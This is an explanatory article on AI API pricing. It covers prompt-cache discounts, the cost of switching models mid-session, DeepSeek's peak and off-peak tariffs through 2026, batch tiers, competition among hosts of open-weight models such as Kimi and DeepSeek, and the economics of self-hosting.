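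OpenAI's automatic cache can also make customers pay to store text without ever getting the discount. Since GPT-5.6, it has stored text up to the end of the latest message, so the next request matches only if it contains that whole message. Suppose the law firm sends 20,000 tokens of standing instructions followed by a different 10,000-token contract each time. By default, the firm pays Astra's write price for all 30,000 tokens, or 30 cents per request, and never gets a cache hit. If it marks the end of the instructions as the place to stop storing, each later request costs 0.8 cents for the instructions and 8 cents for the contract.

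Customers noticed the change. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes*, described tests using requests that shared openings of about 3,900 to 45,000 tokens and were sent three seconds to 15 minutes apart. The cache missed when only the opening was the same. Another forum user, in *Prompt caching returns cached_tokens=0 intermittently*, found that discounts were reliable only when new text was added to the end of a conversation and the earlier text stayed unchanged. OpenAI's guide now explains the cause and recommends marking where the shared opening ends.

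Agents also break their own caches when they summarise a long conversation. If the Astra agent replaces 48,000 tokens of history with an 8,000-token summary after 25 calls, producing and storing the summary costs about 43 cents, mostly for output. Each of the remaining 25 calls is then 40,000 tokens shorter, which saves only 40 cents in total at the cached price. Without caching, the shorter calls would save $8. The discount on cached input therefore removes most of the financial reason to summarise, though an agent may still have to when its context window fills up.

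### Changing model or host in mid-session

Another model can't use the stored numbers, because they come from the first model's weights. A second host of the same open-weight model could use them in principle, but it doesn't have them. Sellers don't share caches between customers either. If they did, someone could submit a guess at a confidential document and learn from the discount whether another customer had sent it.

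A customer who switches models therefore pays full price for the whole conversation again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* warns that changing the model in its programming tool makes the next turn slow and uncached, and the cost grows with the length of the session. If the agent leaves Astra after 25 calls for a model with identical prices, the next call processes 68,000 tokens from earlier in the conversation at $10 per million instead of $0.40, which adds 65 cents.

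Switching to a cheaper model partway through a session may not save money. Finishing the session on Astra would cost $1.42 for input, compared with $1.63 on Fable 5.2, even though Fable's cached price is half of Astra's and its other input prices are the same. A rival with the same percentage discounts as Astra would have to charge about 31% less to make switching worthwhile at this point, and about 76% less with only five calls left. A customer who wants to use several models for one job would do better to give each a separate task with a short prompt than to pass the whole conversation between them.

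Cache discounts lock customers in only for the length of a session, because every new session starts without a cache of its own conversation, whichever company the customer chooses. Suppose a firm runs 10,000 sessions like this one a day and spends $25,100 a day on input. If it moved a day's sessions to a rival with identical prices when each was halfway through, it would lose about $6,500. It could avoid nearly all of that loss by letting open sessions finish and starting new ones with the rival. Even if it moved them halfway through, the savings from a rival that was 10% cheaper would cover the loss in three days.

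Discounts for repeated input can make it harder to switch sellers in a few cases. An agent that works on one job for days has no convenient time to switch. Each seller also has its own rules for how long cached input lasts and how to mark it, so a firm that has tuned its software to one seller's rules must adjust it to get the same hit rate from another. The adjustment mostly takes programmers' time, and the firm makes it once per switch rather than once per session.

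A host that offers no caching is at a much greater disadvantage. Without caching, the 50-call session would cost $6.90 on Kimi K3.1 Pro, nearly four times as much as on Fable with caching, even though Kimi's list price is a quarter of Fable's. One customer who wanted to run DeepSeek models on Azure complained on Microsoft's support forum that agents were "unfeasible" there without caching. The reply suggested OpenAI's GPT models if caching was essential. Hosts have been closing this gap. DigitalOcean was testing automatic caching for 14 open-weight models by July 2026, according to its *Release Note*.

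Prices for the same model still differ widely between hosts. In late November, Modular, one of the hosts in Artificial Analysis' comparison, charged $0.17 for fresh input on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 43% less than DeepSeek itself, and the same as DeepSeek for output. But it charged $0.02 for cached input, more than three times DeepSeek's rate, so the input for the 50-call session would cost 8.7 cents at Modular and 5.5 cents at DeepSeek. It would cost 55 cents at the French host Scaleway, which charged $0.70 for fresh input and $0.14 for cached input.

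## Prices that depend on the hour or on waiting

The DeepSeek prices in that comparison of hosts are peak prices, which apply for seven hours on Chinese working days. The company charges half as much at any other time. A customer who ran the 50-call session on V4.1 Flash late in the evening, Beijing time, would pay 2.8 cents for input instead of 5.5. Fresh input would then cost $0.15 per million tokens, less than Modular's $0.17.

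Other sellers offer a similar discount at any hour to customers who can wait for the answer. Both discounts address the same problem, which is that a host needs enough chips for its busiest hours but has to pay for them the rest of the time too.

### Peak-load pricing

Electricity companies had this problem long before AI companies did. Marcel Boiteux, an economist who later ran France's state electricity company, worked out a pricing rule for it in 1949, and the American economist Peter Steiner published a similar one in 1957. The rule separates running costs, which arise only when somebody uses the service, from the cost of capacity, which the seller pays around the clock. All customers pay the running cost, but those in busy hours also pay the whole cost of capacity, because the seller needs its last power station or server only for them.

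The server from the earlier examples rents for $24 an hour and generates 36 million tokens an hour at full load. Suppose it also uses $2.40 of electricity an hour when full, or 7 cents per million tokens. If demand fills the server for only 35 of the week's 168 hours, those busy hours have to cover the whole week's rent. That rent is $4,032, which comes to $3.20 per million when spread over the 1,260 million tokens generated in busy hours. The price is therefore $3.27 per million tokens in busy hours and 7 cents in quiet ones.

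The general rule gives the price in each hour *h* as

*p*ₕ = *b* + *λ*ₕ

where *b* is the running cost and *λ*ₕ is a charge for capacity. The charge is zero in any hour when the servers have room to spare, and the charges for all the hours of the week add up to *B*, the weekly cost of enough capacity to write another million tokens an hour. In the example *B* is $112, which is 35 times $3.20. If customers were willing to pay more than *B* in total for that extra capacity, the seller should rent more servers. If they would pay less, it has too many.

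These prices reward customers for moving their work by as much as the move saves the host. Suppose a host gets 360 million tokens of work an hour in busy hours and 120 million in quiet ones, so it needs ten servers. If a fifth of the busy work moves, the busy load falls to 288 million and eight servers are enough. The quiet load rises only to 139 million, because the work spreads over nearly four times as many hours. The host saves $8,064 a week in rent on 2,520 million tokens, which is again $3.20 per million. (If it has signed a long lease, the saving has to wait until the lease ends. In the meantime, it has room for more customers at busy times.)

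A price gap that wide might move far more than a fifth of the work. If it moved enough to fill the servers in the quiet hours too, 7 cents would be too low, and the host would have to turn customers away. Economists call this a shifting peak. Steiner's solution is to charge whatever pair of prices just fills the servers in each period, so that customers in both periods share the cost of capacity. If the busy price has to be twice the quiet one, as at DeepSeek, then charging 61 cents in quiet hours and $1.21 in busy hours would cover the cost of a server that is full all week, as would a flat price of 73 cents.

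Under the simple rule, the busy price is 49 times the quiet price, while DeepSeek's busy price is only twice its quiet price. One possible reason for the smaller gap is a shifting peak. Another is that DeepSeek has used its spare chips for research and training at night, so serving a customer at that time still imposes a cost by taking a server away from that work.

The rule also assumes that the seller only wants to cover its costs and use its capacity well. A seller that wants the highest profit will charge more when customers have the least choice about timing, such as when they are working at their desks. Part of a peak rate can therefore be price discrimination, but outsiders can't tell how much from the prices alone.

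### DeepSeek's prices since February 2025

DeepSeek introduced a night discount on 26 February 2025. From 00:30 to 08:30 Beijing time, its V3 model cost half the usual price and R1 cost a quarter, according to *DeepSeek周末半价优惠，梁文锋再次出招* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. R1's output price fell from $2.19 to about 55 cents per million tokens, while daytime prices stayed the same. By spring 2026, DeepSeek was charging the same price at all hours.

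DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 at $1.74 for fresh input and $3.48 for output, with 75% off until 31 May. On 22 May, it announced that it would keep the discounted prices permanently. *DeepSeek's V4-Pro Discount Is Now the Official Price* (VibecodedThis, 2026) lists them as $0.435 for fresh input, $0.87 for output and $0.003625 for cached input. ByteDance and Tencent then cut their prices.

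DeepSeek then announced a price increase. *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the company emailed subscribers on 29 June to say V4 prices would double from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time. The price of V4 Pro's output would rise from 6 yuan to 12 yuan ($1.77) in those hours and stay at 6 yuan at other times. The company said it wanted "better distribution of resources" and a more stable service. The surcharge was still not in force on 5 August, when the newsletter writer karozieminski (2026) checked DeepSeek's documentation for *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*.

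The June plan never took effect in that form. On 13 August, DeepSeek announced a different tariff, which began at midnight Beijing time on 17 August. It kept the June plan's busy hours and two-to-one ratio but raised the off-peak prices as well. The table compares the prices in force before 17 August with the new ones, in dollars per million tokens.

| Model and type of token | Old price, all hours | Off-peak | Peak | Off-peak ÷ old | Peak ÷ old |
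|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro, cached input | $0.003625 | $0.022 | $0.044 | 6.1 | 12.1 |
| V4 Pro, fresh input | $0.435 | $0.66 | $1.32 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| V4 Pro, output | $0.87 | $1.98 | $3.96 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| V4 Flash, cached input | $0.0028 | $0.007 | $0.014 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| V4 Flash, fresh input | $0.14 | $0.22 | $0.44 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| V4 Flash, output | $0.28 | $0.66 | $1.32 | 2.4 | 4.7 |

The off-peak price is half the peak price, but in every row it is at least 50% higher than the old price, so even a customer who moved all its work to the evening paid more than before. V4 Pro's output price rose to 2.3 times its old level off-peak and to twice that at peak.

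The off-peak rate looks like a discount only when compared with V4 Pro's original list price. Off-peak, fresh input costs 62% less than April's $1.74, and output costs 43% less than April's $3.48. But DeepSeek had offered the 75% discount since launch, so customers mostly hadn't paid the April prices. Some price trackers still listed them in August, as karozieminski noticed.

Cached input had the largest percentage increase. V4 Pro's peak price for it rose from 0.025 to 0.30 yuan, or 1,100%, compared with 200% for fresh input and 350% for output. Cached input still costs only a thirtieth as much as fresh input, but before August it cost a 120th as much.

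The size of the increase depends on the work. Summarizing the law firm's 10,000-token contract in 1,000 tokens cost 0.52 cents on V4 Pro before the change. Afterward it cost 0.86 cents off-peak, 1.6 times as much, and 1.72 cents at peak. The 50-call session, with 25,000 tokens of output, went from 8.5 cents to 20 cents off-peak, 2.4 times as much, and 40 cents at peak. Cached input makes up 37% of the session's off-peak bill, up from 14% of the old bill.

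DeepSeek said it was changing its prices "to allocate resources more reasonably" (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). That reason fits the gap between peak and off-peak prices, but it fits the off-peak increase less well, unless DeepSeek's servers were also short of capacity in the evenings. Rai also reported that the company was raising a large amount of money and preparing to go public, which would be a reason to want more revenue at every hour. Other developers were also charging more. 金融界 cites a Morgan Stanley survey of eight Chinese developers, whose average list price for output rose by 80% between the first quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026.

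### The exemptions and the September cut

From Sunday 23 August, DeepSeek charged the off-peak price all weekend. The tariff had started the previous Monday, so weekend peak prices had applied only on Saturday 22 August.

On 19 September DeepSeek also exempted Chinese public holidays from peak prices, according to 金融界's *DeepSeek发布API峰谷时间说明* (2026). The Mid-Autumn and National Day holidays that followed covered six weekdays, which removed 42 hours of peak pricing. DeepSeek also charges off-peak prices on the Saturdays and Sundays when Chinese offices open to make up for some holidays.

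The largest reduction came on 10 September, with V4.1 Flash. The table lists its prices, as reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026), beside those of the model it replaced.

| Type of token | V4 Flash before 17 August | V4 Flash off-peak, from 17 August | V4.1 Flash off-peak, from 10 September | V4.1 Flash peak, from 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
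| Cached input | $0.0028 | $0.007 | $0.003 | $0.006 |
| Fresh input | $0.14 | $0.22 | $0.15 | $0.30 |
| Output | $0.28 | $0.66 | $0.60 | $1.20 |

After DeepSeek's cut, off-peak input cost almost the same as before August, but off-peak output still cost more than twice as much. *DeepSeek宣布降价！最高降幅60%*, an article for the business news service Yicai (刘, 2026), described the cut as a partial correction of the August increase. A customer that sends all its work at peak times pays about twice the pre-August price for input and more than four times for output.

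Lower costs explain at least some of the cut. DeepSeek (2026) said in its launch notice that the stored keys and values for V4.1 Flash take up a quarter of the fast memory and an eighth of the disk space that the previous generation's did. Cached input also had the largest price cut, 57% in dollars.

The same notice announced that from 14 September DeepSeek would answer all V4 Pro requests with V4.1 Flash, at Flash prices. This would have cut V4 Pro customers' peak prices by 77% for fresh input and 70% for output. DeepSeek dropped the plan before it took effect and left V4 Pro's prices unchanged, according to Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026). DeepSeek released an updated V4.1 Flash on 17 October at the same prices as the original, and Artificial Analysis still listed the same peak input prices for it in late November.

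### Who pays the peak price

The peak hours add up to 35 of the 168 hours in a week. A program that runs evenly day and night therefore pays

(35 × 2 + 133 × 1) / 168 = 1.21

times the off-peak price on average. With peak prices at weekends too, the figure would have been 1.29.

Few customers spread their work so evenly. The next table is for a hypothetical firm that sends requests at a constant rate from 9:00 to 17:00 local time, Monday to Friday, outside the Chinese holidays. The local times are for winter.

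| Location | Peak hours, local time | Peak hours in the working day | Average price (off-peak = 1) | Average price of V4 Pro output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 9:00–12:00, 14:00–18:00 | 6 of 8 | 1.75 | $3.47 |
| Delhi | 6:30–9:30, 11:30–15:30 | 4.5 of 8 | 1.56 | $3.09 |
| Berlin | 2:00–5:00, 7:00–11:00 | 2 of 8 | 1.25 | $2.48 |
| London | 1:00–4:00, 6:00–10:00 | 1 of 8 | 1.13 | $2.23 |
| New York | 20:00–23:00, 1:00–5:00 | none | 1.00 | $1.98 |
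| San Francisco | 17:00–20:00, 22:00–2:00 | none | 1.00 | $1.98 |

The peak price mainly affects customers in China and its neighbours. The peak hours follow the Chinese office day and even leave out the lunch break, which suggests that Chinese offices account for much of DeepSeek's load. European firms pay the higher price for part of the morning, and for an hour longer in summer, when their clocks go forward. American firms pay it only if they work at night, but they still pay more for V4 Pro than the $0.87 that everyone paid before August.

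A Chinese firm can avoid the peak price too if its work can wait. The law firm's 10,000 contracts would cost $172 on V4 Pro at 17:00 in Beijing and $86 an hour later. Because the lunch break is off-peak, the wait for the lower price is never more than four hours. Firms whose customers or staff need an answer at once, such as an online shop with an automated help desk, have to pay double during peak hours. If the shop doesn't charge more for help during those hours, the extra cost comes out of its profit or goes into the price of everything it sells.

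Resellers may not pass off-peak discounts on to their customers. APIYI, for example, announced in August that it would bill DeepSeek's V4 models at the peak rate at all times. Its customers in New York would pay twice what DeepSeek charges during their working day, when DeepSeek's off-peak rate applies. If APIYI bought tokens from DeepSeek at list price and at an even pace through the week, it would keep about 40% of what those customers paid.

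Yotta Labs sells the V4 models at one price all day, exactly one and a half times DeepSeek's off-peak rate. The Beijing firm in the table would save 14% by switching to Yotta Labs, while the New York firm would pay 50% more. But Yotta Labs has no lower rate for cached input, so the agent's 50-call session would cost about $3.49 there, compared with 40 cents even at DeepSeek's peak price.

### Paying less to wait

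Most sellers vary prices by how long the customer is willing to wait, not by the time of day. In a batch tier, the customer sends a file of requests and the seller returns the answers within a set time, typically 24 hours, for about half the usual price. GPT-6.2 Astra's input, for example, costs $4 per million tokens in the batch tier instead of $8.

A seller with idle servers can profit from charging half price. Suppose the $24-an-hour server is 30% full with ordinary work at $1.50 per million tokens. After rent and electricity, it loses $8.52 an hour. If the host fills another 40% of its capacity with batch work at 75 cents, hourly revenue rises by $10.80 and electricity by 96 cents, so the server makes a profit of $1.32 an hour. The gain depends on the batch work being new. If ordinary customers move their existing requests to the batch tier, the host does the same work for half the money.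 The long wait discourages them from switching, much as the limits on the bookshop's cheap model kept the law firm from buying it.

One host sells a DeepSeek model this way, which allows a direct comparison of the two systems. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists three prices for V4 Pro:

| Doubleword's tier | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realtime | $1.32 | $0.13 | $3.96 |
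| Async | $0.99 | $0.10 | $2.97 |
| Batch, within 24 hours | $0.66 | $0.07 | $1.98 |

For fresh input and output, the top row matches DeepSeek's peak price and the bottom row matches its off-peak price. The law firm in Beijing could get its summaries for $86 from either company. DeepSeek would return each answer straight away, but the firm would have to send the contracts outside peak hours. If it sent them to Doubleword at 10:00 on a Tuesday, it might not get the answers until 10:00 on Wednesday.

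Batch tiers don't suit agents, because an agent can't send its second request until it has the answer to its first. In a tier that allows 24 hours for each answer, a session of 50 calls could take 50 days. On DeepSeek, a session that starts after 18:00 Beijing time runs just as it would at 15:00 but costs half as much. Doubleword's cached input also costs about three times as much as DeepSeek's, which matters far more to an agent than to a firm processing 10,000 separate contracts.

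In April 2026, Google added Flex and Priority tiers for its Gemini models. Both handle single requests rather than batches. Flex is cheaper than the standard tier, but Google may delay or refuse requests when its servers are busy. Priority costs more than the standard tier and puts requests ahead of other traffic. A company could use Priority to answer customers' questions and Flex to produce reports it will read the next morning.

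Sellers can also ration their chips without changing the price. Subscriptions have no price per token to raise, so a seller might reduce the allowance at busy hours instead. If a plan normally lets people use 20 million tokens in those hours and the seller cuts the limit to 10 million, the effective price per token doubles for anyone who reaches the limit and stays the same for everyone else. The cut affects the heaviest users, whether or not their work is urgent. API sellers also set limits, usually on how much a customer can send at once. In September, DeepSeek allowed 500 simultaneous requests to V4 Pro and 2,500 to V4 Flash at all hours.

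### Scarcity and planning

A price that changed from minute to minute with server load would reflect scarcity most accurately. It would also make it hard for firms to predict their costs, because a job could start at one price and finish at three times that.

DeepSeek's timetable is much easier to plan for. The law firm can work out what a contract will cost next Tuesday at 15:00, provided DeepSeek doesn't change its prices or peak hours, which it did three times in the first five weeks. But a timetable reflects only the usual pattern of demand. DeepSeek charged the off-peak price all day on Sunday 20 September, even though many Chinese offices were open to make up for a holiday. The price also stays the same if a fault shuts down half the servers or a popular new app doubles the traffic.

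A fixed timetable can create a small peak of its own. A Beijing firm with a long job to run has good reason to start it at exactly 18:00, when the price halves. If thousands of firms do that, the load jumps at that moment.

Batch and Flex tiers avoid this because the seller decides when the work runs. It can see how full its servers are and start waiting jobs as soon as there is room, even mid-morning. Batch also attracts work from every time zone that can wait, while DeepSeek's peak price gives a firm in New York no reason to move its work to another hour. Batch and Flex prices are as predictable as DeepSeek's, but the customer can't tell when the answer will come. Batch therefore suits a firm with many independent documents and no deadline, while DeepSeek's timetable suits one that runs agents.

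### Whether customers moved their work

DeepSeek wrote in September that peak and off-peak pricing "continues to balance demand", but its notice gives no traffic figures. The evidence on how customers responded is anecdotal. 刘 reported that some developers complained in August that the peak price had risen too far and the models were no longer good value. These complaints don't show that developers left, or even that they moved their work to the evening.

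DeepSeek cut Flash prices and exempted weekends and holidays from peak pricing, but kept the peak price at twice the off-peak price throughout. This suggests that the company benefited from the gap, though the benefit may simply have been extra revenue from customers who couldn't shift their usage to off-peak hours. The weekend exemption suggests that DeepSeek had spare server capacity on those days, though it may also have been a response to the complaints.

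Comparing hourly traffic before and after 17 August would not establish whether customers moved their use to the evening, because DeepSeek raised all its prices that day. A fall in daytime use could also mean that customers had switched to other providers. The June plan would have been a better test because it left the off-peak price unchanged.

The working weekends come closer to a test of whether customers put off work to avoid the peak price. On 20 September and 10 October, many Chinese offices were open, but tokens cost half as much as on an ordinary weekday. If customers normally delay work, a larger share of traffic than usual should have arrived between 9:00 and 18:00 on those days. DeepSeek could check this from its billing records.

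## How open weights limit prices

A Beijing firm that objects to DeepSeek's peak price can buy the same model from another company, because DeepSeek publishes the weights. Many people expect this freedom to hold prices down across the whole market, including those of closed models. The argument treats open-weight models as a commodity, like wheat, and has four steps:

1. Anyone may download the weights and sell access to the model.
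2. Customers care little which host they use, since every host runs the same model.
3. Hosts therefore undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of serving the tokens.
4. The developer of a closed model can charge more than that only if its model is worth the difference to the buyer.

Suppose two hosts can each serve the same model for 67 cents per million tokens, and both charge $2. If one cuts its price to $1.90, it takes all the other's customers and its profit rises by about 85%. The other responds by charging $1.80, and the cuts continue until the price is near 67 cents. The cuts stop sooner if neither host has enough chips to serve everyone, because the more expensive host then keeps the customers its rival can't serve.

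The last step also has a simple form. Let a job be worth *V* to the buyer when the closed model does it and *v* when the open one does. If the open model costs *p*, the closed seller can charge at most

*P* = *p* + (*V* − *v*)

If an open model summarises a contract for 3 cents and a closed model's summary is worth 5 cents more to a law firm, the closed model's seller can charge the firm up to 8 cents.

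### Who may sell an open-weight model

DeepSeek releases V4 Pro under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run, change and resell the model. Other Chinese developers now set conditions for their best models. Under Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. A firm that runs K3 only for its own staff needs no agreement. The older Kimi K2 licence required large companies only to display the model's name (Willison, 2026).

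The $20 million threshold in Moonshot's K3 licence includes revenue from all of a company's businesses. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives the example of a start-up that earns $19 million, all from selling model access, and owes Moonshot nothing. A cloud company with $10 billion in revenue could need an agreement as soon as it starts selling K3. Alibaba and MiniMax have put similar thresholds in the licences of their flagship models, Qwen3.8-Max and M3, though Alibaba still releases a smaller Qwen model on permissive terms.

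Moonshot uses the licence to ask cloud hosts for a share of their sales. In August it was seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3 on their clouds, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026). It had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud companies. If a host gives up a share *r* of its revenue and spends *c* on serving, it must charge *c* / (1 − *r*) to break even. With a 30% share, a host that spends 67 cents on serving must charge at least about 95 cents.

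The size of Kimi models is another obstacle to hosting them. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them for each token, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). K3 is just as large, yet 21 companies, including Amazon, were selling it by early October. Anyone may host DeepSeek's models, and small companies may also host Kimi's, but large ones have to negotiate.

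### Whether hosts are interchangeable

In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured how much hosts of the same open-weight models differed in the last quarter of 2025. Their data come from AI Ping, a Chinese service that lists 29 hosts and routes customers' requests among them. They combined samples of the service's request logs with price lists, continuous speed measurements and tests of whether each host accepted standard request formats.

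List prices varied little. For popular models, most hosts charged within 5% of the developer's own price. The service behind those prices varied much more:

- The same model could be fast at one host and slow at another, and the developer's own service was not always the fastest.
- Some hosts answered more than a million requests with fewer than 0.3% of them too slow, while others approached 5%. (The study doesn't publish its definition of "too slow".)
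- Some accepted shorter texts than others, which rules them out for a long document at any price.
- An average of 12.2 hosts offered each tested model in OpenAI's request format, but only 3.6 did so in Anthropic's.
- Some hosts reported success and returned an empty answer, so the customer's software couldn't tell that the request had failed.

A customer who needs fast, dependable answers can't treat these hosts as equivalent, which weakens the second step of the argument. The uniform prices are also weak evidence for the third step. Hosts pay different rents and use different software, so if each had cut its price to its own cost, it is unlikely that they would all have ended up near the developer's price. They probably copied that price and competed on service. Competing on service can still reduce their margins, because faster answers cost more to produce.

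Prices differed enough for some customers to save money. About 1.5 million requests to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B sent through AI Ping's router cost 4,577 yuan, 37.8% less than the 7,355 yuan the same tokens would have cost at Alibaba's list price. For DeepSeek-V3.2, routing raised the average output speed by about 90%. Several of the researchers work for the company that runs AI Ping, so they had an interest in the result. They also didn't check whether the answers were equally good, and hosts can save money by storing the weights less precisely, which may make a model slightly worse.

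Discounting was more common a year later. ModelIndex.ai, a price comparison site, listed 26 offers for Kimi K3 on 5 October in *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Moonshot's own offer was $3 for input and $15 for output. Of the other 25, seven matched those prices, 14 cost less for input and sometimes for output as well, and four cost more. The table shows six of the 26 offers, with median speeds for prompts of about 10,000 tokens, the length of the law firm's contract.

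| Host | Input | Output | Wait for first token | Tokens per second | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | $3.00 | $15.00 | 2.8 s | 43 | 100.0% |
| Parasail | $3.00 | $15.00 | 0.9 s | 235 | 99.0% |
| Alibaba | $3.45 | $17.25 | 1.6 s | 36 | 98.6% |
| DigitalOcean | $2.55 | $12.95 | 1.3 s | 38 | 100.0% |
| Phala | $1.95 | $9.75 | 2.8 s | 74 | 96.8% |
| InferenceNet | $0.67 | $14.00 | 57.9 s | 7 | 99.8% |

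Parasail charged the same as Moonshot and generated text more than five times as fast. Phala was 35% cheaper than Moonshot and faster, but at 96.8% availability it would be down for about 23 hours in a 30-day month. InferenceNet charged very little for input but had a wait of nearly a minute.

Tencent Tech's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* says that open weights would not naturally lead so many hosts to charge nearly the same price, though it found no evidence that Moonshot tells hosts what to charge. Revenue sharing may partly explain the similar prices. A host that owes Moonshot a share of its revenue has less room to cut prices, and Moonshot earns more per token from hosts that charge more.

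### Undercutting DeepSeek

DeepSeek's licence gives it no share of other hosts' revenue, so its V4 models are a better test of how far rivals push prices down. The next table compares DeepSeek's own prices with three rival offers from early October. ModelIndex.ai listed these offers in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0423 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) and *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The last two columns give the cost of summarising one contract and of the 50-call agent session, including 25,000 tokens of output.

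| Model and seller | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | One contract | 50-call session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro, August version: DeepSeek, peak | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 | 1.72¢ | 40¢ |
| V4 Pro, August version: DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.66 | $0.022 | $1.98 | 0.86¢ | 20¢ |
| V4 Pro, August version: Ionstream | $0.149 | $0.088 | $1.48 | 0.30¢ | 35¢ |
| V4 Pro, April version: Baidu | $0.171 | $0.014 | $0.341 | 0.21¢ | 7.5¢ |
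| V4.1 Flash: DeepSeek, peak | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | 0.42¢ | 8.5¢ |
| V4.1 Flash: DeepSeek, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | 0.21¢ | 4.3¢ |
| V4.1 Flash: Morph | $0.023 | $0.010 | $0.424 | 0.07¢ | 4.7¢ |

Rivals can undercut DeepSeek's peak-hour surcharge. Ionstream would summarise the contract for 83% less than DeepSeek charges at peak hours and 65% less than it charges off-peak. Ionstream is less competitive for agents, because its cached input costs twice DeepSeek's peak rate and four times its off-peak rate. An agent session at Ionstream costs 13% less than at DeepSeek's peak price but 73% more than at DeepSeek's off-peak price. An agent that can wait until off-peak pricing starts at 18:00 Beijing time is therefore still cheapest to run with DeepSeek. The pattern is similar for V4.1 Flash.

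DeepSeek's older weights limit its prices too. It can charge more for V4 Pro, but it can't withdraw the version it published in April. Baidu sells that version at 7.5 cents for the session, less than the 8.5 cents DeepSeek charged before the August increase. Some customers will want the newer version's improvements, but many are slow to upgrade. Li and colleagues found customers still using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B after newer Qwen models had come out, perhaps because they had already tested their software with it.

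It is harder to say whether these prices have fallen to serving cost, partly because Baidu doesn't publish its cost of serving V4 Pro. Some low prices may be promotions. Others may last only until a host's servers fill up, since a host with idle servers gains from any price that covers its electricity.

The offer that looks cheapest can also change overnight. *DeepSeek raises OpenRouter prices on three V4 models* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenRouter's price for V4 Pro went from $0.66 for input and $1.98 for output to $0.115 and $4.00 on 1 November, then to $0.22 and $9.50 on 20 November. OpenRouter had probably begun to show another host's price, although the headline attributes the change to DeepSeek. The original prices are DeepSeek's own off-peak rates, while the later ones resemble those of small hosts such as Wafer, which charged $0.12 for input and $4.20 for output in October.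 At the 20 November rates, the law firm's contract would cost 1.17 cents, which is more than at DeepSeek's off-peak rates, even though the input price is two thirds lower.

### Renting a server instead

A customer can also avoid the hosts' prices by running the model itself. The server from the earlier examples costs $24 an hour, or $17,280 for a 30-day month. If a host charges $2 per million output tokens, the server pays for itself above

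$17,280 ÷ $2 = 8,640 million tokens

a month. At full speed the server generates 25.92 billion tokens a month, so it has to be busy a third of the time. More generally, the break-even load is the cost per token at full load divided by the host's price, here $0.67 ÷ $2.

A law firm with 10,000 contracts a month needs only 10 million tokens of output, which a host would sell for $20. Even a very large firm could fail to break even on the server if its requests came only in office hours. The server can generate at most 6.3 billion tokens in 22 eight-hour working days, which is too few to cover its cost if the firm also pays for nights and weekends.

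The calculation leaves out several costs. The table adds an engineer at an assumed $15,000 a month and a second server to take over when the first fails.

| Costs included | Monthly cost | Break-even output | Share of one server's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server | $17,280 | 8.64 billion tokens | 33% |
| One server and an engineer | $32,280 | 16.14 billion tokens | 62% |
| Two servers and an engineer | $49,560 | 24.78 billion tokens | 96% |

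The server also has to process input. Suppose the host charges 40 cents per million input tokens, and the server processes input twice as fast as it generates output. A 10,000-token contract with a 1,000-token summary then costs 0.6 cents at the host and takes as much server time as 6,000 tokens of output. Excluding the cost of the engineer and the spare server, the firm breaks even at 2.88 million contracts a month, which is two thirds of the server's capacity, up from one third when only output is counted. The firm would also need software as efficient as the host's, because software can change a server's output several times over.

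Reuters reported that analysts expect few customers to run K3 themselves. But self-hosting can limit what hosts charge their largest customers. If a host raised its price from $2 to $6, a customer's own server would need to be only 11% full to pay for itself. Moonshot's licence exempts internal use, so a bank with enough work could avoid both the host's margin and Moonshot's share. This advantage disappears as competition pushes the hosted price towards 67 cents, because the customer would have to keep its server full day and night to break even.

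### How developers of open-weight models earn money

If competition pushed the price down to serving cost, the developer would have nothing left to pay for training. Developers of open-weight models have found several ways to avoid this problem.

DeepSeek earns money from its own API, although it lets anyone sell V4 Pro. It relies on running the model more cheaply than others can, and its low price for cached input suggests that it can do this for agents. Moonshot's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $300 million in June to more than $1 billion by August, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026).

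A developer can also sell a model before releasing its weights, as Moonshot did for about twelve days with K3.1 Pro. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro 99 days after K3. If K3.1 Pro stays its best model for as long, the head start covers about 12% of that time. Some rivals took longer to start offering the model. Microsoft (2026) announced K3.1 Pro on its Foundry service on 10 November, with the American host Fireworks running it. Holding back the weights for longer would earn the developer more money, but it would give customers fewer reasons to prefer an open model.

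Licence fees are newer and less certain. At K3.1 Pro's price of $10 per million output tokens, a 30% share would give Moonshot $3 without it having to rent any chips, which matters because its access to chips is limited. But the revenue thresholds exempt many hosts. Huxiu reports that SiliconFlow, the largest independent token seller in China, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025. According to the newsletter Interconnected, revenue sharing is also a political risk because it gives Moonshot a visible income from American companies while the US government is considering ways to block or discourage the use of Chinese open-weight models.

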